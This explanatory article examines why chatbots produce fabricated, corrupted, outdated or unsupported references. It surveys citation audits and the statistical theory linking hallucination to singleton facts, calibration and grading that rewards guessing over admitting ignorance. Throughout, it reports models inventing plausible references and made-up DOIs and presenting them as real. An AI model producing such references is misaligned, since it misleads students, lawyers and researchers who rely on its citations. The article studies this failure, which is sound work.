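# Fabricated, outdated and skewed references from chatbots

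## How a chatbot produces a reference

A chatbot is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. The best known are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic) and Gemini (Google). Many people use chatbots to look for sources, such as students who want papers for an essay or lawyers who want earlier cases on a point of law. The references a chatbot gives may be bibliography entries, court cases, identifiers or web addresses.

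Some references from chatbots point to papers that don't exist or web pages that don't open. Others cite real works that later ones have superseded. The real works also tend to be ones that are free to read online. These faults are hard to spot because the way a chatbot writes usually gives a bad reference the same form as a good one, with plausible names, a real journal and even a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers register for an article.

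### Predicting the next token

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them to continue a text. The model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Claude's tokens average about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model uses all the tokens so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same request can produce different references when repeated.

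The probability of a whole text is therefore a product:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

Each factor measures how well a token fits what stands before it. No factor measures whether a paper exists.

The weights come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous body of text and learns to predict each next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a woman who, instead of turning left, "turned ___". The model's early guesses are close to random, but training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights until "right" or "around" becomes likely. After pretraining, the model is still poor at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant, partly by having people rank alternative answers and shifting the weights towards the answers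 they prefer. The model then tends to answer a request for five papers with five tidy entries. Whether post-training also makes it more likely to guess than to admit ignorance depends on how developers reward and grade answers.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, but the boundary is not sharp. Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5's training data run through July 2025 but that its knowledge is most reliable only through January 2025, presumably because much of what would be written online about the months in between had not yet appeared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 puts the cutoff at June 2026.

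Training data also have gaps. Anyone can read open-access work online for free, while only subscribers or buyers can read paywalled work in full. An open-access article may have passed the same peer review as any other. OpenAI states that it does not intentionally collect web content from sources it knows to be behind paywalls, and Anthropic's web crawler skips pages that require a sign-in. Both companies also train on data from other suppliers, so a paywalled text may still be in their training data.

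### Patterns and memorised strings, but no catalogue

After training, only the model's weights remain. OpenAI describes its models as "learning machines, not databases". A library catalogue has one record per work, so a search for a work that does not exist returns nothing. A language model has no such records and always produces a next token. The most likely tokens may form a statement that no source was found, but they may equally form an author's name.

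OpenAI adds that its models keep no copies of their training text. This may be true of the files on its computers, but models can reproduce some strings exactly when the training text repeated them often enough. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty topics in computer science, without search, and checked all 100 references by hand. GPT-4.1 reproduced the references for many papers with more than about 1,200 citations almost word for word, in one case listing all twelve authors in order. But it gave one paper with 19,612 citations a title that mixed the real one with the phrasing of a survey article.

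The model's titles and first authors became accurate at fairly low citation counts, while co-authors and journal names stayed mostly wrong until a paper had around 1,000 citations. The accuracy of publication years showed no relation to citation count. Niimi suggests that the model fills in a year typical of the topic. A simpler possible explanation is that it copied the year from the prompt, which contained a sample entry dated 2023. The four faulty references that Niimi compares with their true records are all dated 2023.

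### One fabricated reference, field by field

Niimi also gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which ranks customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy, GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent article, attributed to four authors and dated 2010, in the *Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice*. The output can't tell us why the model produced this reference, but the order of the fields shows how a reference like it can arise.

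The model wrote the author field first. After a question about marketing, the surnames of marketing researchers are likely tokens, and "Chitturi" is one. "Raghunathan" was a likely continuation because researchers with those two surnames have published together. The year 2010 is plausible for such authors. The title opens with "RFM and CLV:" (CLV stands for customer lifetime value), as does a real title by other people. The subtitle, about using customer data for better decisions, would suit many marketing papers. The journal is real, and an article with that title would belong in it. Almost any journal could have an article in volume 12, issue 1, on pages 1–10.

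If the request had asked for a DOI, the model would have made one up the same way. Many articles from the same publisher share the first part of a DOI, so a model can get that part right from the pattern alone. The rest identifies a single article, and here there was no article. A made-up DOI leads nowhere or to somebody else's paper.

So each field was likely to follow the one before it, but the complete reference matched no publication. A reader who looked up only the lead author's surname, or only the journal, would have been reassured.

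Small error rates compound quickly across a reference. Suppose a reference has ten fields or fragments, each is right 95% of the time, and errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If each is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 35%.

In practice, errors cluster within references, so treating them as independent is a simplification. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models with publicly downloadable weights write 108,000 computer science references without looking anything up. When asked for fifteen references at a time, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the strongest of the nine, got 13.1% of author fields right, 40.2% of titles, 40.6% of years, 38.6% of venues and 53.5% of DOIs. If these errors were independent, about 0.4% of references would be correct in every field, but 8.0% were. Models tend to reproduce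 well-memorised references in full and to get several fields wrong in unfamiliar ones.

Every model that Chen and colleagues tested did worst on author names, which seems to contradict Niimi's finding that the first author is among the easier details to get right. The likely explanation is that a complete author list is much harder to reproduce than the first author alone.

### When the chatbot searches first

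A search chatbot retrieves web pages before or while it answers. A deep research agent is a search chatbot that runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Both add the retrieved text to the user's question in the context window, which is the text that the model can draw on as it writes. The context window then often contains the correct details of a paper. But in many systems the model still writes the reference itself, token by token, and nothing forces it to copy those details.

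Szeider (2026), in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, measured how much copying improves references. He took 104 papers from DBLP, a database of computer science publications, and gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 loose descriptions of them, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025". The model had to return complete references in three setups. In the first, it could search the web. In the second, it could search DBLP and write out the reference from the results. In the third, it could search DBLP but passed only the chosen record's key to a program, which fetched the record and saved it to a file. The results are averages over three runs.

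| Outcome | Web search | DBLP, model writes | DBLP, program copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
| Details missing | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| Wrong details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |

The two DBLP columns differ only in whether the model or a program writes the reference. When the model wrote it, it left out DOIs, volumes and page numbers but added no false values. With web search, the model did add false values, changing "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad" and supplying page numbers it had not found. Having a program copy the record did not prevent references to the wrong paper, since a program copies a wrong record just as accurately. The test somewhat favours copying because the answer key also came from DBLP, so a copied record of the right paper could not be marked wrong.

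Chatbots still make many errors when the task is easier. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search chatbots (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for the full reference. The chatbots got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of references had no error. The errors again clustered in the same references. If errors in the nine fields had been independent, only about 18% of references would have been error-free.

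Rao and Callison-Burch believe that the chatbots often find the right paper and then rebuild its details from memory. Their main evidence is that accuracy was much higher for famous papers, even with search switched on. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because famous papers are also easier to find on the web, and the companies' interfaces don't show whether a given detail came from a retrieved page or from the model's weights.

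Some academic search tools use ordinary code, rather than the model, to add references. Aaron Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, describes a typical design. The system retrieves records and labels each one, and the model drafts an answer that cites only the labels. The code then checks every label against the retrieved records before adding the references. If a label matches no record, the draft goes back to the model. In a small, informal test of 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, Tay found no fabricated ones, though a number had wrong years or other minor errors, mostly from the underlying index.

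### Six faults to keep apart

People often call any bad reference "hallucinated". The word covers faults with different causes, and a check that catches one can miss another.

| Fault | What is wrong | What a check turns up |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | The work does not exist | No index or catalogue lists it |
| Corrupted reference | The work exists, but its author, year, journal, DOI or another detail is wrong | The title leads to a record that differs |
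| Invented URL | The web address never existed | An error page, and normally no archived copy |
| Dead URL | The web address once worked and no longer does | An error page, sometimes with an archived copy |
| Real source that does not support the claim | The work does not bear out the sentence that cites it | All details match; only reading the work exposes the fault |
| Real source that is out of date | A newer edition, finding or rule has replaced the work | All details match, and so may the claim; only later work exposes the fault |

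Web pages disappear all the time for reasons unrelated to chatbots, a process known as link rot, so a model can reproduce an address exactly even though it has since stopped working.

Researchers disagree most about the line between fabricated and corrupted references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of reference lists in computing education research, counts a reference as hallucinated only if repeated manual searches find no matching publication and some of its details are demonstrably false. A missing author or venue is not enough. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify references, also counts references to real papers that give the wrong venue or another work's DOI.

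The definition of a hallucination can greatly change the measured rate. Of Niimi's 100 references, 17 matched no known work, 68 matched a real work but had some detail wrong, and 15 were entirely correct. The hallucination rate is 17% if only non-existent works count, and 85% if references with any wrong detail count too.

Even the label check that Tay describes does not catch the last two faults in the table. The code can confirm that a cited paper was among the search results, but not whether the model overstated the paper's findings or whether a newer study has overturned them.

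## Reference lists written from memory: an audit of ten models

A model without a search tool has to write references from its weights alone. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models working without search and looked them up in the scholarly databases CrossRef, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar. Naser counted between 11.4% and 56.8% of the references as hallucinated, depending on the model. But these rates include corrupted references as well as fabricated ones, and the models probably copied many of the references from a list rather than writing them from memory.

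### How the audit worked

The ten models were small or mid-sized and came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral. Naser left out the largest models, such as Claude Opus, and specialised reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3. The 101 topics came from four fields: AI, biomedicine, climate and environmental science, and structural engineering.

Each model did three tasks. In the memory task, it had to list important papers on a topic. Naser asked for recent work in some of these prompts and classics in others, and all of them included the instruction "Only cite papers you are confident exist. List at least 8 papers." In the selection task, the model had to pick the five most relevant papers from a list. In the control task, it had to explain the topic without citing anything. Naser ran each prompt three times.

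A program then compared every reference with the closest database records and gave it a score out of 100:

score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. A reference passed if it scored at least 80 against a record in any of the databases. In the headline rates, every reference that scored below 80 counts as hallucinated.

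Suppose a real title has ten different words and the model gets the authors and year right but replaces two words of the title. The two titles then share eight of twelve distinct words, so the score is 40 + 20 + 20 = 80 and the reference just passes. With three words replaced, the score drops to about 72 and the reference fails. A reference with a perfect title also fails if only half the authors match and a wrong year earns nothing, because the score is 60 + 10 + 0 = 70. All of these references point to a real paper, so the ones that fail are corrupted, not fabricated.

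### Rates by model and field

Naser also reported results with a looser pass mark of 65.

| Model | Developer | References | Hallucinated (pass mark 80) | Hallucinated (pass mark 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | OpenAI | 3,555 | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | OpenAI | 3,293 | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek | 8,471 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 8,105 | 33.5% | 11.8% |
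| GPT-4o-mini | OpenAI | 7,824 | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 6,802 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | Mistral | 7,976 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 7,745 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 8,952 | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 6,834 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. With the looser pass mark, Haiku's rate rose by 3.6 percentage points instead of 8.0. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have changed the training data or made the model more cautious in ways that backfired, but the audit can't test either idea. Size had a more consistent effect. At both pass marks, Llama 4 Maverick did better than the smaller Scout, and GPT-5-mini did better than the smaller GPT-5-nano.

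The rate also varied by field, from 26.6% for AI to 39.4% for biomedicine, 41.8% for climate and environmental science and 50.1% for structural engineering. Naser attributes this to the many preprints, blog posts and conference papers that AI researchers put online, whereas structural engineers publish mostly in subscription journals, so less of their work appears on the web. Rates can differ just as much within one discipline. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had thirteen models write references in forty areas of computer science. The average share of invalid references ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for research on digital libraries.

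When fabrication rates differ between fields, the cause could be the familiarity of the topic or some other habit of the field. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) therefore compared topics within psychiatry in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews on each of three disorders and checked all 176 references by hand. GPT-4o fabricated 6% of the references on major depression, which has a very large literature, but 28% of those on binge eating disorder and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder.

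Narrower questions had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the fabricated share rose from 17% in a general review to 46% in a review of digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, it fell from 32% to 24%. Each figure comes from a single review with 17 to 36 references, so only the gap between depression and the other two disorders is large enough to be meaningful evidence.

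### Two problems with the headline rates

The strict pass mark makes fabrication look more common than it is. Of the references Naser counted as hallucinated, 58.3% scored between 65 and 79, meaning they nearly matched a real paper. Another 31% scored between 50 and 64, and 4.7% between 30 and 49. Only 6.0% scored below 30 and did not visibly resemble any paper in the databases.

Naser also had GPT-4.1-mini search the web for a sample of 225 references. It classified 71 of the 75 near matches as real, along with all 75 references that had passed and 8 of the 75 with lower scores. If near matches count as real, the overall fabrication rate falls from 41.7% to 17.4%, and the rates for the ten models range from 9.3% to 23.8%.

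Naser concludes that models mostly distort real references rather than invent new ones. This is plausible for the near matches, but less so for the references scoring between 50 and 64. Academic titles share so many words that a completely invented one will usually resemble some real title. We therefore can't tell from a score in that range whether the model distorted a real title or combined common phrases into a new one.

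The near matches may also be unreliable. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, used a similar score and checked a sample by hand. Of 35 references in their middle band, 16 were fabricated, only 4 were real, and the other 15 could not be settled. Part of the contrast with Naser's results comes from how they compared titles. Their measure gives a high score when one title contains most of the words of another, so a short, vague invented title can score close to a match with an unrelated paper. Naser's measure is stricter, so its near matches should include more real papers. Still, a language model judged Naser's sample, and language models can be poor judges of references. When Xu and colleagues showed each of their thirteen models 100 references, half of them valid, the models classified only 38% correctly on average, which is worse than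 guessing.

The second problem makes the models look better than they are. Naser reports rates of 74.1% for recent work and 55.0% for classics in the memory task. A combined rate should lie between those figures, but the overall rate is 41.7%, probably because it includes the selection task, in which the models only had to copy papers from a list. Naser extracted the 69,557 references from all 15,150 responses, without excluding the selection task.

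This could change the ranking. Each model gave 1,515 responses, and subtracting those for the memory and control tasks leaves 606 for the selection task. At five references each, that makes 3,030. GPT-5-mini produced only 3,555 references in total. If it picked five papers every time, it wrote only about 525 references from memory, and most of those would be the 406 it hallucinated. Naser suggests that OpenAI may have trained the small GPT-5 models to cite only when they are confident, but the low rate may instead reflect how few references they wrote from memory. Xu and colleagues, who supplied no list, found that 50.9% of references from the full-sized GPT-5 were invalid.

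A rough correction for both problems assumes that none of the 29,028 hallucinated references came from the selection task. The rates for the memory task then imply that the models wrote between 39,000 and 53,000 references from memory. About 12,100 references scored below 65, which is 23% to 31% of that number. So perhaps a quarter of the references written from memory did not closely match any real work.

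### Corrupted references, field by field

The distinction between fabricated and corrupted references already mattered in early tests of ChatGPT. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each write short papers on 42 topics, then searched by hand for all 636 cited works. They counted a reference as real if its title and authors matched or nearly matched those of an existing work. By this standard, 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Among the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained a substantive error. In total, about 38% of GPT-4's references were fabricated or contained a substantive error.

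The chatbots most often got numbers wrong. In GPT-4's references to real works, 16% of dates, 6% of author names and 3% of titles were wrong, and 13% of the articles and chapters had a wrong volume, issue or page number. Linardon and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o's references two years later. DOIs were wrong most often (38%), followed by volume and page numbers (about 30%). GPT-4o also gave DOIs for 33 of its fabricated references, and 21 of them led to a real article on a different subject. A working DOI is therefore evidence that the cited paper exists only if the page it opens has the same title.

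In biomedicine, author lists are the main problem. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 69 passages from published papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it without searching. When a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier for it, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The models usually got the first author right and then invented the co-authors. Walters and Wilder found far fewer wrong names, perhaps because their topics drew on many books and general works with only one or two authors.

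A model can cite a real paper but list the wrong authors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 named real papers with working identifiers about equally often, in 76.6% and 77.6% of their responses. But Opus listed the right authors for those papers 78.7% of the time, and Sonnet only 28.7%.

Errors also follow different patterns when a chatbot can search. Rao and Callison-Burch found that when a search chatbot got the first author, year or type of publication wrong, it usually got the journal and DOI wrong as well. This suggests that it had described a different paper, or another version of the same one. Other errors affected a single field, most often because the chatbot left it out. The chatbots omitted 10.1% of the details they should have given and invented 1.8%. Leaving out an issue number is less serious than describing a different paper, which sends the reader to the wrong source.

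### Results for newer models

Models larger and newer than those Naser tested still fabricate references. Topaz and colleagues tested 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, although OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger ones. The five models from 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their responses and got every detail right in 31.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 got every detail right most often, in 54.6% of its responses, and GPT-5.5 did so in 48.1%. The test was hard because the reference that the researchers removed was itself fabricated in 50 of the 69 passages, so there may be no real paper that fits the sentence exactly.

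GPT-5.5 did somewhat better on an easier task. In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) gave it the title, authors and abstract of 1,000 papers from leading journals and asked for twenty relevant references for each, which it had to supply without looking anything up. They ran the test at low and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. A program found matching records for 78.3% of the references at low effort and 84.8% at high effort, and the share with no close match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%. The extra reasoning helped in every research field.

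The consumer version of ChatGPT, which may search the web, also cites mostly real references but often gets their details wrong. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, a test on orthopaedic guidelines, 7.1% of 2,736 references were fabricated, but fewer than half were correct in every detail.

These rates depend so much on the task that they can't be compared directly. For example, Naser counted 28.9% of DeepSeek-V3.1's references as hallucinated, and Xu and colleagues counted 14.2% as invalid. In a biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, the model named a real paper with a working identifier in only 45.4% of its responses.

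### Why real references recur and invented ones vary

Naser found that a title was more likely to match a real publication if more than one model gave it. The match rate was 16.5% for titles that only one model gave, 87.4% for titles that two models gave, and 95.6% for titles that three or more gave. The pattern was similar when the same model was given the prompt three times. Of the titles that appeared in only one run, 28.6% matched, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two.

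If a model has memorised a reference well, that reference has a high probability every time the model answers the question, whereas an invented title is one of many that would fit the topic about equally well. If a memorised paper appears in half of a model's answers, the next run has a 50% chance of naming it again. If the model instead makes up one of a thousand equally likely titles, the next run has a 0.1% chance of repeating it. Different models also tend to memorise the same papers because they learn from much of the same text, but they are less likely to invent the same ones.

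The selection task may inflate Naser's figures, because models that pick from the same list will agree on real papers. But other tests support the basic pattern. When Xu and colleagues repeated their prompts, 51% of GPT-5's valid references repeated a title it had already given, compared with 4% of its invalid ones. Topaz and colleagues gave models published passages that had contained a fabricated reference, and the models' answers bore little resemblance to the original fabrication.

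Agreement is a much worse test of which references to discard. In the experiment by Mobini and colleagues, about 37% of the references that GPT-5.5 gave at low effort reappeared at high effort. About 89% of these had a matching record, but so did about 72% of the rest. Keeping only the repeated references would have discarded more than half of the verified ones. Agreement also favours well-known papers, and it shows only that a work exists, not that its details are right or that it supports the claim.

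Naser also trained a program to spot hallucinated references from their text alone. Given one real and one hallucinated reference, it identifies the hallucinated one about 88% of the time, or 83% when the references come from a model it was not trained on. The main clue is the author list. Only 5% of hallucinated references include "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. Such a program can help readers decide which references to check first, but it makes too many mistakes to replace checking them.

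### Does asking for references cause the problem?

The 3,030 responses to the control task contained no references. Naser infers that hallucinated references are "prompt-induced" rather than an intrinsic tendency of the models. This inference is weak because the control instructions included "Do NOT cite specific papers, authors, or references". The result shows only that the models followed this instruction. A better control would have asked the same questions without mentioning references.

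Even a perfect control would explain only why references appear, not why some are false. The request gives a model the opportunity to invent a reference, but whether it does depends largely on what it has learned. A model that has memorised the relevant papers can answer the same request correctly.

How the prompt is written still seems to matter. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems, including ChatGPT 5.1 and Gemini 3. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid or inconsistent references, and looser prompts with more unsupported claims. The sample is small, but it suggests that dropping the requirement may partly replace one fault with another.

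*Paper Pilot* (2026), which presents a system for drafting scientific papers, reports a test in which GPT-5.2 had to include citations. The model fabricated 34 of 135 distinct references. In 27 of these, it attached made-up authorship details to the identifier of a real paper.

But a more demanding request does not always produce worse references. Zhao and colleagues asked models for a paragraph with five references, and then for a broader survey with eight. The share of references that their program could confirm rose from 38.1% to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet, but fell from 9.0% to 2.0% for the much weaker Qwen 2.5-14B. The broad survey may have let Claude cite well-known papers it had memorised, whereas Qwen may have memorised few. When the researchers combined the survey with other restrictions, including a narrow range of publication years, Claude's share fell to 10.6%.

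Models also differ in how often they decline to give a reference. Topaz and colleagues asked every model for a complete reference, but Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, explaining that it could not supply reliable details. This helped give it the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, at 10.2% of all responses, or 21.3% of those in which it gave a reference. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time. The other 24 models declined less than 3% of the time, and most never did.

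## Why training and grading reward a guess

Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech and their co-authors give the most developed explanation of why models make up answers instead of declining to answer. They argue that pretraining leads a model to make false statements about facts that follow no pattern, even if its training data contain no errors. Developers then compare models on tests that give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. The pretraining argument rests on theorems, but these apply less well to references than one might expect.

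### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, consider facts that nobody can work out from other facts, such as birthdays. People can learn to do new sums by seeing enough examples, but they can't infer the next person's birthday even after reading a million others.

Training data never contain every fact of this kind. To estimate how much is missing, Kalai and Vempala use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. It relies on what later work calls the singleton rate:

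singleton rate = facts that appear exactly once ÷ all statements of such facts in the training data

Suppose the training data contain 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are the only statement of that person's birthday. The singleton rate is then 20%. If we collected more text from the same sources, about 20% of the new birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays were not in the original data. Facts that appear only once were nearly missed, so their number indicates how many others were missed.

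The theorem also depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance. A language model is calibrated, in the sense used here, if the statements it produces with a certain probability have that same probability, on average, in real text. A forecaster can be calibrated without being accurate, for example by giving the yearly average every day.

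Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration. If the model gave some group of texts too much total probability, scaling that probability down would improve its predictions, and training keeps making adjustments that improve predictions.

About 20% of real birthday statements are missing from the training data, so a calibrated model has to give about 20% of its probability for birthday statements to birthdays it hasn't seen. The model can't tell which date is right for the people whose birthdays are missing, and 364 of the 365 dates are wrong for each person, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements.

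Kalai and Vempala prove that, for at least 99% of possible training sets:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

Here n is the number of training documents, and miscalibration measures how far the model departs from calibration, from 0 to 1. With a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The third term is tiny for facts that have an enormous number of false versions, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why, but for birthdays it is 300/364, or 0.82, which leaves no guarantee. A later theorem covers this case.

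### Why generating is harder than judging

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the argument to other kinds of error, to models that answer questions, and to training data that include "I don't know". They compare generating a text with judging whether a given text is valid. In their imagined judging test, half of the items are real examples, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test. It labels a text as valid if it gives that text a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The result is:

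error rate in generating ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid responses, and δ is the model's miscalibration at the 1/E threshold. The factor of 2 comes from the two ways to fail the judging test:

- If the model accepts a false text, it must have given that text a probability above 1/E. The same text makes up only 1/(2E) of the judging test, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate in generating.
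- If the model rejects true texts, it gave each of them a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model gives low-probability texts about as much probability in total as they have in reality. True texts can take up at most V/E of that total, so the rest goes to errors.

Suppose a model has learned the birthdays asked about in 80% of questions and treats all 365 dates as equally likely for the other 20%. Each of those dates gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects the correct dates along with the wrong ones. The correct dates it rejects make up 10% of the judging test, and doubling this gives 20%. Each question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is 2/364, or about 0.5%. Subtracting this from 20% means the model must get at least 19.5% of birthdays wrong. Its actual error rate is 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%.

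Kalai and colleagues also give a new version of the singleton bound that applies to birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This is an approximation for very large datasets, because the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this rate, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. They also prove that a calibrated model can have an error rate close to the singleton rate, so no theorem of this kind could guarantee a much higher one.

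### Why the theorems don't explain most fabricated references

Nobody can deduce a paper's authors and page numbers from its topic, so references seem to be facts without a pattern. But Kalai and Vempala point out that most references appear more than once in the training data. Authors and publishers want people to find their work, so even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on the author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala conclude that there is "no inherent statistical necessity to hallucinate reference titles". They make an exception for very recent work, which has not yet had time to spread.

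Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) also note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of the 2025 paper, that references should have a low singleton rate but have been a prominent source of errors. This is consistent with the theorems, which give a minimum error rate, not a maximum. But it means something else must cause most fabricated references.

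Kalai and colleagues suggest that language models are a poor way to store references. To show how a model's design can cause errors, they use trigram models, an older technology that picks each word based on the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model can't reliably choose between "her mind" and "his mind" because it uses only the words "out of", and more training data would not help. Today's models don't have this weakness, but their weights have to encode every paper along with everything else in the training data. A database built from the same data would be more reliable.

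None of these papers tests whether this explanation holds for references, but it fits Niimi's finding that GPT-4.1 got many details wrong even for papers with hundreds of citations. A paper with 300 citations appears in 300 reference lists, so it's unlikely to be a singleton even if the training data include only some of those lists.

The theorems may still matter for obscure papers and URLs. What follows is inference, because none of the papers discussed here measured how often references or URLs appear in training data.

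The singleton rate depends on the training data, not on the web as a whole. Developers remove duplicates and can't collect every page, so a thesis or a local government report may be left with a single mention. Some details of a reference may also appear less often than others. For example, a paper's title may appear in forty reference lists but its DOI in only two, because many citation styles leave DOIs out. This would help explain why Linardon and colleagues found more errors in DOIs than in any other detail. The theorems also assume that questions come up as often in use as they do in the training data. Someone who asks for papers on a narrow topic is asking mostly about rarely mentioned work, so the error rate for that request could be far above the overall singleton rate.

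URLs fit the theorems better than titles do. The address of a news story or a PDF often contains a date or an identification number that nobody could infer from the headline, and few other pages may link to it. False addresses also far outnumber true ones, which makes the V/E term negligible. But some websites build addresses from page titles, and these aren't patternless facts because a model can get them right without having seen them.

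### Tests of the singleton bound

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the theory in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, using models small enough that they could control all the relevant training data. They first trained simple models, which choose each item based on the one before, on 10,000 statements about films. Each statement listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often the statements repeated. As the rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%.

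The error rate was thus about half the singleton rate. This is consistent with the theorem, which subtracts miscalibration, because the models also became less calibrated as the singleton rate rose.

If miscalibration lowers the minimum error rate, deliberately making a model less calibrated might reduce its errors. Miao and Kearns tried this with four small language models trained on invented biographies. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the biographies ten times each. In the smallest model, T5-Small, false statements fell by about 40%. The model had become overconfident about the repeated biographies and so produced fewer uncertain statements. Its accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, although it would have kept improving under ordinary training.

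The effect was smaller in the two versions of GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Repeating biographies late in training increased the models' errors, and repeating them early reduced errors by only 8–10%. The method may also make a model mention the repeated facts too often. The experiments support the link between singletons and errors, but they don't show that repetition would reduce errors in a large chatbot.

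Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid all errors by giving up calibration. They say that a model "innovates" if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, and they prove that a model that innovates will almost certainly produce some false statements, whether or not it is calibrated. The proof assumes that the training data don't indicate which unseen statements are true. If at most K statements are true and U are unseen, then any unseen statement the model might produce has at most a K/U chance of being true, which is tiny.

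Their bounds also address a weakness in the original theory. Without an extra assumption about how probability is distributed over unseen facts, Kalai and Vempala's guaranteed minimum error rate shrinks as the training data grow and eventually disappears, so enough data might eliminate errors. Das and Srivastava rule this out without the extra assumption, but their minimum is lower by a factor of K + 1, where K is the number of true facts. With a million true facts and 20% of probability missing from the training data, it is about 0.00002%. The result shows that some error is unavoidable in principle, but it isn't a useful estimate of how often errors occur.

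They trained simple models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether each generated text could be a review. The share of generated texts that were new closely tracked the share that failed this test. The experiment provides little evidence about truth, however, because a text can read like a review without making any true claim.

The result suggests that a chatbot could avoid fabricating references by giving only those in its training data and otherwise saying that it had none. It would lose almost nothing by doing this. Although new sentences are often useful, a reference that a model gives from memory but has never seen is almost certain to be false.

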